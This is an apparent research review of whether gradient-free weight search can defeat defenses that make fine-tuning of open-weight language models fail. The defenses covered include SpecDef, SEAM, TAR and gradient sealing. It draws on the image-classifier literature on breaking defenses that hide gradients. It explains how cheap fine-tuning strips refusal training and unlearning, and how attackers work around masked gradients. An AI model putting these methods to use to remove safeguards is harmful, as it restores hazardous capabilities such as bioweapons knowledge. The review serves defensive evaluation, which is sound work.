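# Gradient-Free Weight Search Against Defenses That Obstruct Fine-Tuning

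## Safeguards on downloadable models, and search with and without gradients

Gradient-free weight search changes a neural network by making small random changes to its weights, scoring the results, and moving the weights toward the changes that scored well. Ordinary training instead uses calculus to compute gradients, which indicate how to adjust the weights. Researchers have built safeguards for downloadable AI models that make these gradients misleading or useless. Whether gradient-free search gets around such safeguards matters because nobody can recall a model's weights after release.

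### Open weights and who controls the training

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word of a text. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users can only send text to the model and receive text back.

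Developers add safeguards to downloadable models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) covers two common kinds. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. The second is knowledge restriction, which makes the model do badly on questions about topics such as biological weapons but keeps its general abilities. Methods that try to suppress knowledge a model already has are called unlearning.

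Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small new dataset. Companies routinely do this for harmless reasons, but it also strips safeguards, often at very low cost. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a case in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has also broken state-of-the-art unlearning methods, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

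A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps some control over it. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the user chooses the data, while the provider chooses the algorithm and its settings and can filter what the user uploads. A weight holder (a person who has the weights on their own machine) has no such provider and chooses the data, the objective, the optimizer and the number of steps. They can also try again after every failure or drop the usual optimizers altogether.

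A safeguard on an open-weight model has to survive deliberate fine-tuning. Research on tamper resistance aims to make the compute needed to remove one closer to full retraining than to a few fine-tuning steps. Full retraining is the natural ceiling, since an attacker with that much compute could train a model with no safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who has unrestricted access to the weights but will not use a significant fraction of the compute that the original training took. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, likewise exclude anyone with the resources to train from scratch or to distill the model (train a new one to imitate it).

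In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) add the condition that a successful attack must leave the model useful for ordinary work as well as give it the forbidden capability. This requirement seems right, because if an attack wrecks the model's general ability, the attacker has probably just fitted the model to the attack data and gained little from having the released weights.

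Papers differ in how much freedom they give the attacker. Wang and colleagues allow any learning rate and optimizer, and Li and colleagues allow any training objective, optimizer and schedule. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assume a much more limited attacker, who leaves a small protected component alone and has a single GPU and on the order of 100 harmful examples. They make no claim about more general optimization procedures.

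The wider definitions include attackers who search without gradients, but the analysis and experiments tend to assume gradients. Li and colleagues define a broad class of attacks and then analyze a single gradient step. Rosati and colleagues test their own defense against four optimizers, three of them chosen because they take account of curvature, but all four rely on gradients.

### Loss, gradient and the narrow valley

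Training reduces a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next word. When the dataset consists of harmful answers, a low loss means the model readily produces them.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight: how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Backpropagation computes all of these slopes exactly. It works backward through the network with the chain rule, and the whole list costs only a few times as much as computing the loss once, which is why nearly all training uses it. Gradient descent then takes a step downhill:

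new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The largest usable step size η depends on curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes as the weights move. For a one-weight loss L(x) = ½ax², where a is the curvature and the minimum is at zero, the slope is ax, so one step takes x to (1 − ηa)x. If η is below 2/a, the multiplier lies between −1 and 1 and x shrinks toward the minimum. Above 2/a, every step overshoots by more than the last one did, and x diverges. The largest stable step size for gradient descent is therefore about 2 divided by the largest curvature.

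With more weights, the curvature differs by direction (the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, records these curvatures), and the direction with the highest curvature limits the step size η for all the others. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a long, narrow valley with steep walls (curvature 20) and a gently sloping floor (curvature 1). The limit is 2/20, or 0.1. At η = 0.09 gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11 it makes good progress along the floor, but its bounces between the walls keep growing. From a start one unit from the minimum in each direction, the loss rises from 10.5 to about 383 in ten steps.

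Suppose the walls become a thousand times steeper, with curvature 20,000, while the floor stays the same. The largest stable step falls to 0.0001, and halving the distance left along the valley floor takes about 6,900 steps instead of about 7.

The condition number, usually written κ, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. It is 20 in the first valley and 20,000 in the second. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) builds a defense on the standard result that links κ to the speed of gradient descent. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent with a well-chosen fixed step size multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by at most 1 − 1/κ per step. This guarantees that the squared distance shrinks by at least 5% per step when κ = 20, but by only 0.005% when κ = 20,000.

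But a weak guarantee doesn't rule out fast progress. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the formula is only an upper bound on the remaining distance, and that the loss can still drop quickly if the slope at the starting point is large. In the first valley, for example, one step at η = 0.05 from the same start lands exactly on the valley floor and cuts the loss from 10.5 to about 0.45. An attacker who only needed a loss below 1 would have succeeded in one step, despite the high condition number.

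The 2/curvature rule is also exact only for bowls like these. When Cohen and colleagues trained real networks with plain gradient descent, the largest curvature rose to 2/η and stayed near it, while the loss fluctuated but kept falling over the long run. Nobody had planted extreme curvature in those networks, though, so it is unclear how far an attacker can rely on the result.

### Searching without a gradient

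A gradient-free method uses only values of the loss, or of some other score. It compares the values at nearby points and steps toward the better one. For example, let L(w) = (w − 3)² and start at w = 0. The loss is 8.41 at w = 0.1 and 9.61 at w = −0.1, which suggests moving right. Dividing the difference in loss by the distance between the points gives a finite-difference estimate of the slope, −6, which in this case is exact. For a model with many weights, the usual approach is to perturb all of them at once, a small step each way along a random direction, and compare the two losses. An evolution strategy similarly scores many randomly perturbed copies of the weights and moves toward the perturbations that did well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that this needs only forward passes, unlike backpropagation.

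The size of the nudge, called the perturbation radius, affects whether the probes give a useful slope. Suppose someone rounds the toy loss to the nearest whole number, which turns the curve into a staircase. The slope at w = 0 is now exactly zero, so gradient descent never leaves the starting point. Probes at ±0.05 both return 9, so their estimated slope is also zero. Probes at ±0.1 return 8 and 10, which gives an estimated slope of −10. This is too steep but has the right sign. Averaging the rounded loss over random nudges of that size turns the staircase back into something like a ramp. This average is called the smoothed loss, and gradient-free methods in effect descend it rather than the original loss.

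The rounded loss is a small example of an obfuscated gradient, which is one that is missing, wrong, random or numerically useless even though the underlying function can still be optimized. The term comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a model to make errors.

In that research the attacker keeps the weights fixed and searches over inputs, which are images or, for a language model, prompts. The weight holder instead keeps a set of examples fixed and searches over the weights. The mathematics looks similar, but results may not carry over directly because the number of values to search over is very different. A typical research image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while a language model has billions of weights.

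### Three ways to obstruct the gradient

A gradient-obstructing defense is a change to the released weights meant to make fine-tuning toward a harmful task fail. There are three kinds, which differ in what they do to the gradient.

Some defenses make the loss curve so sharply in some directions that any stable learning rate is too small to make progress. Zheng and colleagues do this by raising the condition number of the harmful task. SpecDef, from Rosati and colleagues, does it by rescaling parts of the weights without changing the model's outputs.

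Some defenses misdirect the attacker's gradients. SEAM, a method by Wang and colleagues, trains the model until its gradients on harmful and benign data point in opposing directions, so that learning the harmful task damages the model's other abilities.

Some defenses flatten the gradients, which leaves an attacker with little to guide fine-tuning. Li and colleagues push the inputs of selected units far into the negative range, where the units' derivatives are zero or nearly zero. Huang, Zeng and colleagues insert one layer that blocks the backward pass on harmful data and a second that restores the model's normal output.

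A defense can be of more than one kind. The method of Nguyen and colleagues both raises the condition number and flattens the gradient, for the reason given above. TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, fits the scheme less neatly because it trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks without aiming for a particular loss shape.

### Three positions and two questions

One view is that gradient-free search defeats defenses that only hide gradients. If the harmful loss still slopes downward and the defender has only corrupted the gradient, an attacker can find the slope by testing nearby weights. Attackers have already broken a series of adversarial-example defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients. Because of this precedent, Rosati and colleagues reject noisy, high-variance gradients as a basis for defending open weights.

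Another is that steep curvature hinders any search method. A weight holder who gives up backpropagation still has to descend the same loss surface, with worse information about which direction lowers the loss.

Another view is that attackers have not needed gradient-free search. Rosati and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning against ten earlier defenses, including TAR, and broke all ten by varying the learning rate. If that is typical, the simpler attack is enough, and gradient-free search won't matter until someone builds a defense that withstands fine-tuning.

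These positions are partly compatible, since each could be true of different defenses. Where they conflict, the disagreement is about two questions.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning every weight of billion-parameter language models without gradients, and beating established reinforcement-learning methods on several measures. Researchers had long believed that evolution strategies could not scale that far. A pair of probes gives the whole slope when there is only one weight, but a tiny part of it when there are billions, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to the gradient. Qiu, Gan and colleagues were trying to improve models at ordinary tasks, however, and getting past a defense may be harder.

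A defense can hide the gradient or change the loss itself. The staircase example hides a slope that a large enough perturbation radius recovers. Smoothing doesn't help in the narrow valley, because averaging a parabola over random perturbations raises it by a constant but leaves its curvature unchanged. The smoothed loss is just as steep, so the same limit on step size applies. Published defenses are more complicated than either toy example, and for some, including SEAM, it is not obvious which example is the better model.

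## The case that gradient-free search defeats hidden gradients

The evidence that a hidden gradient gives little protection comes mostly from image classifiers, neural networks that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. Researchers proposed many defenses for these networks in the late 2010s, and other researchers soon broke most of them, some by rebuilding a usable gradient and others by searching without one. Only the searches without a gradient directly support the case for gradient-free search, but the rebuilt gradients also show that the weaknesses remained.

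### Adversarial examples

When researchers make adversarial examples from pictures, they usually cap the distortion. A common cap lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which leaves the picture looking the same to a person. The attacker looks for a picture within the cap that the classifier mislabels.

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the cap, and repeats. Researchers then report the share of test pictures the classifier still labels correctly, which usually falls to about 0% without a defense.

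A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights and any defense, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Someone who holds a model's weights has white-box access.

High accuracy under attack can mean that few adversarial examples exist or that the attack was bad at finding them, and it is hard to tell which from the accuracy alone.

### Three ways to hide a gradient, and three repairs

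Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attackers, but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which came in three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defense includes an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes only in jumps, like the rounded loss described earlier, so it gives gradient descent no useful signal. Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forward but replaces the jumps with a smooth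 function of similar shape on the backward pass. BPDA is especially easy to use against defenses that clean up a picture and return something close to the original, such as JPEG compression, because the attacker can skip the cleaning step on the backward pass.

The designers' attack had left a thermometer-encoded classifier with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which teaches the network to label adversarial examples correctly. That version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training does without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the network never adapted to a strong attack because it had trained against a weak one.

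Stochastic gradients come from defenses that act randomly each time the network runs. One such defense resizes and pads each image by random amounts. A gradient from one run reflects one random draw, so a step that helps the attacker on that draw may not help on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws. The defense's designers had called an attack over so many draws "computationally impossible", but EOT cut accuracy to 0%, from the 32.8% they reported under their strongest attack.

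Defenses that run a long computation before classifying can cause vanishing or exploding gradients, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If a hundred steps each have a derivative of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻³⁰, which is useless to an attacker even though the output still depends on the input. The attacker can get around this with a change of variables called reparameterization. Suppose the defense first cleans the image x with a slow procedure g. The attacker sets x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker can then search over z and skip g when computing gradients.

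Reparameterization worked less well in practice. Defense-GAN replaces each picture with the nearest one that a trained image generator can produce, so the attacker can search over the generator's inputs. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's pictures, but the defense altered them because its search for the nearest picture was imperfect. They used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. They count this as a partial break and the other six breaks as complete.

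The two defenses that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed, although the claims were modest, at 47% for one and about 15% for the other under a smaller distortion limit.

The seven breaks are strong evidence that hiding a gradient leaves the underlying weakness in place, but none of them used gradient-free search. The attackers studied each defense, found the part that spoiled the gradient and worked out a substitute for it. A gradient-free attack needs no such analysis, which is much of its appeal, but the seven breaks don't show whether it works.

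### Searching with scores alone

Gradient-free attacks on classifiers were first developed for black-box attackers, who have no access to gradients. The best-known early one is ZOO (zeroth-order optimization), which Chen and colleagues published in 2017. It estimates the slope for individual pixels from finite differences in the classifier's scores, then uses those estimates for descent. Ilyas and colleagues followed with an attack based on natural evolution strategies (NES), which perturbs all the pixels at once with random noise and needs far fewer queries. One variant works even when the classifier returns only its top label.

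*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of search for a different purpose. Its attacker has full access to the network but does not rely on its gradient. The paper defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss within the distortion cap minus the loss the attack reaches. A robust model and an obscure one can score equally well against a weak attack, and only a stronger attack reveals the difference.

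Their stronger attack was simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method that dates from 1992. SPSA uses the two-sided random probe described earlier, with a direction v in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. For a picture x and nudges of size δ, the estimated slope for pixel i is

[loss(x + δv) − loss(x − δv)] / (2δvᵢ)

For a picture with two pixels, a and b, and a loss of 3a + b, the gradient is (3, 1). If v is (1, 1), the formula gives (4, 4). If v is (1, −1), it gives (2, −2). Both are wrong because each pixel's estimate includes the other pixel's effect, but their average is exactly (3, 1). More pixels cause more interference, so the attacker has to average over more directions. After averaging, the attacker takes a step, pulls the picture back within the cap and starts again.

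Uesato and colleagues compared the three methods on an undefended network that correctly labels 75% of clean pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack.

| Finite-difference estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

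SPSA and NES perform nearly identically here. ZOO performs far worse, although this version left out some of the shortcuts its designers used on ImageNet. The budget matters a great deal, because someone who tried only 256 estimates per step might have concluded that an undefended network was fairly robust.

SPSA had two clear successes against defended networks. The first was against JPEG compression, which shatters the gradient. The defended network had kept 15% accuracy against adversarial examples built on the undefended version, and SPSA reduced this to 0%. The second was against PixelDefend, which uses a model of typical images to make each picture more typical, in many small steps, before classifying it. The gradient vanishes over those steps. Accuracy was 75% under the strongest of the original attacks and 10% under SPSA, though the SPSA figure comes from only 100 pictures because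 the attack took so much computation.

Athalye and colleagues had attacked PixelDefend with BPDA under the same distortion cap and reduced its accuracy to 9%. Each team built its own version of the defense, so the match shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, the attack with a repaired gradient and the attack with no gradient produced almost the same result, as one would expect if the defense had only hidden the gradient.

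Uesato and colleagues broke two more defenses with gradients, so gradient-free search accounts for only two of their four breaks. One defense cleaned images with a fully differentiable neural network, so running PGD on the whole system cut its accuracy under attack from 75% to 0%. The other, random resizing, fell from 36% to 1% once they averaged over the randomness.

A crude estimate can beat an exact gradient because, as in the staircase example, SPSA measures the loss over a finite distance and can pick up a broad slope that the exact gradient misses. However, Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free optimizers as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones. Their main experiments used up to 8,192 estimates per step for up to 100 steps, or roughly a million runs of the network for one image, although many attacks finished within ten steps.

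### A test for masked gradients

These results led to a routine check. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise anyone who proposes a defense to run at least one gradient-free attack and compare it with the gradient attacks. If the gradient-free attack does better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking, the general name for gradients that don't help an attacker. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also has the gradient, so a gradient attack that works properly should almost always do better. The paper also recommends comparing the attacks on each image, because an average can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

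Thermometer encoding shows how the check works. Its designers reported that adversarial examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues took the greater success of the attack with less information as a sign of masking, and their own attack confirmed this.

Adversarial training passes the check. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, an adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of pictures.

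A later defense also passes. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, extended adversarial training to unlabeled images. They used an ordinary classifier to guess the labels, then trained a new network to keep its answers stable when an attacker distorted the images. Their strongest CIFAR-10 model kept 61.1% accuracy against PGD, which uses gradients, and 64.9% against SPSA, which doesn't. The gradient attack was slightly stronger, as it should be if the gradients aren't hidden.

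But 61.1% overstated the model's robustness. A more thorough gradient attack, which targets each wrong label in turn, lowered the figure to 56.3%. Uesato and colleagues found that, for some of the images on which only this attack succeeded, PGD's final loss depended on its random starting point, which they take as evidence of some masking. So SPSA's weaker result was good evidence against severe masking, but it did not rule out a mild case, which here was worth almost five percentage points.

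### What fools gradient-free attacks

Gradient-free attacks can also miss weaknesses in a defense. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately worthless defense. The researchers were planning a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles, with a warm-up round against fixed attacks. These included SPSA and an attack that used only the classifier's final label to move along the boundary between the two labels. The defense, which takes three lines of code, adds a little random noise to the picture, runs the classifier, and returns exactly 1 for the winning label and 0 for the other.

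The noise stops the label-only attack because it shifts the boundary slightly on every run. The clipped output stops SPSA because small perturbations no longer change the score, so every finite difference is zero. The underlying network is as vulnerable as before. Carlini and colleagues describe both problems as general. Rounding or thresholding the outputs defeats attacks that need confidence scores, and randomized models were the most common cause of failure for the gradient-free attacks of 2019.

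More recent defenses target score-based search by distorting the network's scores before the attacker sees them, without changing the winning label. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) breaks an earlier defense of this type, which makes the reported loss oscillate so that it sometimes rises when the true loss falls. The attack switches between lowering and raising the reported loss whenever progress stalls, and it cut the defended network's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%.

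Their replacement breaks the wave into disconnected pieces. In the setting they illustrate, the defense reports a true loss L between 0 and 8 as either 2.4 + 0.7L or 2.4 − 0.3L, switching formulas every 0.8 units. Suppose the attacker has a picture with a true loss of 3.5, which the defense reports as 1.35. The attacker then finds a better picture, with a true loss of 2, but rejects it because the reported loss rises to 1.8. Reversing direction doesn't solve the problem, because under the other formula the reported loss falls with the true loss, and the attacker can't tell which formula applies.

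The distortion has a limited range, however. The formulas always return 8 or more for true losses between 8 and 16, and never more than 8 for true losses below 8. An attacker whose step is large enough to cross from one band to the next would see the losses in the correct order. A wider probe helps for the same reason it helped on the staircase, although the cap on distortion may prevent a large enough step.

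Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe a wrapper that uses the network's true gradient to alter the returned probabilities, so that the gradient an attacker would infer points well away from the true one. They prove that, for small probes, a random-search attacker wrongly accepts or rejects a step with probability at least θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. At 50 degrees, which is typical of their ImageNet measurements, the error rate is at least 28%. At 90 degrees the attacker does no better than chance. The guarantee weakens as the probes get larger.

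On CIFAR-10, the success rate of one leading random-search attack fell from 87.76% to 4.15%. But the attacker had only 1,000 queries per image, and Carlini and colleagues say black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 are not unusual. Javeri and colleagues tried two attacks meant to get around such defenses, and the better one succeeded on 30.12% of ImageNet images. The defense seems to slow the search considerably, at least within 1,000 queries, without removing any adversarial examples.

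### From pixels to weights

These wrappers work only if the attacker has to read the scores through the defender's software, so none of them would stop someone who holds the weights. That person can run the model on their own machine, delete the wrapper, switch off any added noise and compute the loss from the raw probabilities. To distort that attacker's scores, a defender would have to build the deception into the weights, which means changing the loss itself.

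SPSA needs only loss values, which a weight holder can measure at any setting of the weights. It got past shattered and vanishing gradients in classifiers, so it should also get past them in a language model.

There is also some reason to think that weights with low harmful loss exist for the search to find. When a safeguard suppresses knowledge that a model already had, the weights from before the safeguard have low harmful loss and may not be far away. For a capability that the model never had, nothing comparable guarantees that a nearby solution exists. The weight holder also has no distortion cap and can change the weights by any amount, provided the model remains useful.

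Other differences favor the defender. An adversarial picture has to fool the classifier once, while new weights have to produce harmful answers to questions that were not in the attacker's dataset. Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defense is no more robust if it makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one, but designers of tamper-resistant models want that kind of slowdown, on a much larger scale. A gradient-free attack could therefore succeed by the standards of the 2018 literature and still need so much computation that the weight defense achieves its purpose.

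The weakest step in the argument is the jump in dimension from pictures to model weights. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 3,000 numbers, and SPSA brought an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier below 5% accuracy with 2,048 runs of the network. ImageNet pictures have about fifty times as many numbers and needed substantially more runs, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to the higher dimension. The 8,192 random directions in their largest setting span about 5% of the dimensions of a 224 by 224 picture, but less than 0.001% of the dimensions of a model with a billion weights. The classifier results don't show that the search still works at that scale, and Qiu, Gan and colleagues' work with evolution strategies is the main reason to think it might.

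If someone applies the masking test to weights, a gradient-free search that removes a safeguard where fine-tuning failed would be as strong a sign of masking as it was for classifiers. A failed search could mean that the defense is sound or only that the model is too large for the search. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a similar model without the defense to confirm that the attack works at all, and that control seems essential for language models.

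## The case that steep curvature makes fine-tuning impractical

A defense can obstruct fine-tuning even when the gradient is accurate, if the harmful loss curves so steeply that the attacker must take very small steps. Rosati and colleagues have developed this argument furthest. They treat resistance to harmful fine-tuning in terms of convergence rate, the number of training steps the attacker needs to reach a low harmful loss. The defender changes the weights once, before release, and tries to make that number as large as possible without losing the model's ordinary abilities.

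### Why steeper curvature means more steps

The argument depends on the smoothness constant, L. A loss has smoothness constant L if moving the weights by a distance d never changes the gradient by more than L × d. L is at least as large as the largest curvature, and for the parabola ½ax² it equals a.

Suppose an attacker runs gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L. Each step lowers the loss by at least g²/(2L), where g is the length of the gradient. As long as the gradient is longer than some small target ε, every step lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2L). But the loss starts at most LD²/2 above its minimum, where D is the distance from the released weights to the minimum. Dividing the total possible drop by the drop per step gives a number of steps that always brings the gradient down to ε:

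steps = (L × D / ε)²

Nesterov's accelerated method is faster. It carries over part of each previous step as momentum and measures the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. On a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, it gets within ε of the minimum loss in

steps = √(2 × L × D² / ε) − 1

With D = 1 and ε = 0.1, raising L from 20 to 20,000, as in the narrow valley with the steeper walls, increases the step count given by the formula for ordinary descent from 40,000 to 40 billion. The count given by the formula for accelerated descent increases from 19 to about 630. Acceleration therefore removes most, but not all, of the slowdown from high curvature. The step counts of the two methods aren't directly comparable, because ε limits the gradient in one formula and the loss in the other.

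Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, although Rosati and colleagues present them as the number an attacker needs. A particular attack may succeed in far fewer, as the one-step success in the narrow valley showed. No method that uses only gradients can beat the accelerated rate on every convex loss, but that limit comes from the hardest such losses, and a real harmful loss need not be one of them.

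A more practical argument is that steep curvature can leave an attacker with no usable learning rate. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn at all when the learning rate is below about 10⁻⁶, because the updates are too small to have an effect. High curvature can push the largest stable learning rate below that threshold, so that every rate is either unstable or too small.

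However, the floor is an empirical finding, and it depends partly on how long the attacker is willing to train. In the paper's main experiments, a learning rate counted as too low if the model had not learned the task after 510 steps.

### What else a defender could change

Another defense Rosati and colleagues considered is placing the model in a bad local minimum, a valley with high harmful loss that gradient descent can't leave. They rejected this because such valleys seem to be rare in deep networks and computationally intractable to find. An attacker could also escape one by adding random noise to the updates.

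A defender could also increase D, the distance to weights that perform the harmful task well. But pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, which is why fine-tuning takes so little compute. Unlearning methods that try to push the weights away from those solutions have not worked well against fine-tuning. In one of the paper's comparisons, applying unlearning to the model first made hardly any difference to the defense.

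They reject noisy gradients as a defense because an attacker can average out the noise. They also doubt that flattening the loss would help, since a flatter loss permits a larger learning rate. For example, on the parabola ½ax² with a = 0.001, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1,000 lands exactly on the minimum. A defender who flattens the loss in some directions therefore has to keep it steep in others, so that the attacker can't take larger steps.

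That leaves curvature as the quantity to raise.

### How SpecDef works

Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), raises curvature by enlarging parts of the weight matrices. Multiplying by a matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis by factors called the matrix's singular values, and another rotation.

A network with three weights and no activation functions shows why large singular values cause high curvature. Let its output be a × b × c × x, where x is the input. The slope of the output with respect to a is b × c × x, which changes at the rate b × x as c changes. If b becomes a thousand times larger, so does this curvature.

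The paper proves a version of this for matrices. The largest curvature of the network's output is at least the largest singular value of a middle matrix, times terms for the surrounding layers and the input, times two factors between 0 and 1. These two factors measure how well the stretched directions of neighboring matrices line up. If they don't line up at all, the lower bound is zero, so SpecDef enlarges many singular values in several matrices to make alignment more likely. In tiny three-layer networks, the average curvature rose from about 1.5 to 580 as the singular value rose from 1 to 1,000. The proof covers the network's output. Its extension to the loss assumes that the model still does badly on the harmful data, and the bound weakens as the model gets closer to a solution.

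SpecDef takes four steps:

1. The defender chooses some of the model's weight matrices.
2. The defender computes the singular values of each.
3. The defender multiplies the largest few by a multiplier, α.
4. The defender inserts an extra layer after each matrix, which shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged maps (3, 5) to (6, 5). With α = 1,000, the enlarged matrix maps (3, 5) to (6,000, 5), and the inserted layer maps this back to (6, 5). The defender needs the extra layer because scaling the input to the activation functions between existing layers generally doesn't scale their output by the same factor.

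According to the paper, SpecDef preserves "zeroth-order behaviour", meaning the function's outputs and loss values as opposed to its first and second derivatives. The phrase does not refer to zeroth-order (gradient-free) optimizers, and whether high curvature slows those down is a separate question.

Fine-tuning breaks the balance between the enlarged matrix and the layer that compensates for it. Suppose a model contains a single weight of 2, and SpecDef enlarges it to 2,000 and inserts a second weight of 0.001, which keeps the product at 2. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, almost regardless of the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step might change the original weight from 2 to 2.01. In the defended model, a step of the same size would change the inserted weight from 0.001 to 0.011, which raises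 the product from 2 to about 22.

Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with α equal to one divided by the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns. If that rate is 10⁻⁶, α starts at a million. In practice, they often found that much smaller multipliers were enough.

### Tests on language models

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, after an unlearning method had suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology. The model scored 20% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. The attack retrained it on questions from the same test, with accuracy measured on a held-out set. SpecDef enlarged the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen matrices.

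A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, the attacker used all 510 steps, or perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a doubling means the attack has damaged the model. Rosati and colleagues call this divergence and count it as a success for the defense, because an attacker wants a working model. They ran each setting three times, at five learning rates spanning a factor of 30.

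Without SpecDef, the attack passed 60% accuracy at all five rates, in 26 to 120 steps on average. With a multiplier of 1,000, every run diverged at the four higher rates, but at least one run at the lowest rate did not. With multipliers of 2,500 or more, every run diverged at every rate. At 10,000, the runs lasted 10 to 13 steps on average, and final accuracy was between 19% and 22%.

Ten earlier defenses failed against the same kind of fine-tuning, so this looks like a large improvement. But SpecDef did worse in a second experiment, which trained the model to answer harmful questions it would normally refuse. At a multiplier of 10,000, the highest of the five learning rates was the only one at which all three runs diverged. Every run diverged at every rate only when the multiplier reached a million. The results in between are hard to interpret because the classifier that scored the answers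 sometimes flagged garbled text as harmful.

Rosati and colleagues also tested SpecDef on GPT-OSS-20B against an attacker using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. The undefended model gave harmful answers more than 60% of the time after 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef's multiplier set to 10,000, every run diverged at all three learning rates. With it set to 1,000, the highest rate was the only one at which every run diverged.

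How well the defense works also depends on which matrices it modifies. Defending a single attention output matrix with a multiplier of 10,000 kept the share of harmful answers below 6% at each of three depths in the network. Defending one of the matrices that expand the signal inside a feed-forward layer worked near the input, but deeper in the network it left the share at about 55%.

A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because it enlarges the gradients without making training unstable, so the model learns faster. In one case, the researchers added SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000 to a model protected by RepNoise, an earlier defense by some of the same researchers. Harmful answers passed 60% in about 40 steps, whereas RepNoise alone had kept them below 10% for about 2,600 steps at the lowest learning rate.

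Ordinary performance changed little, as expected from a method that leaves the outputs unchanged. At multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and a billion, scores on four standard benchmarks shifted by at most one point, and perplexity barely changed.

SpecDef has other drawbacks for ordinary users, though. It blocks fine-tuning on all data, including harmless data, and defending every layer roughly doubles the model's size. Quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits) broke the model immediately when the researchers tried it as an attack. They present this as a failure for the attacker, but many people quantize open-weight models for harmless reasons, such as running them on a laptop.

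### Whether a lower learning rate gets through

The sweeps for language models covered the learning rates at which the undefended model learns. But SpecDef enlarges the gradients as well as the curvature, so a defended model may learn at rates too low for an undefended one.

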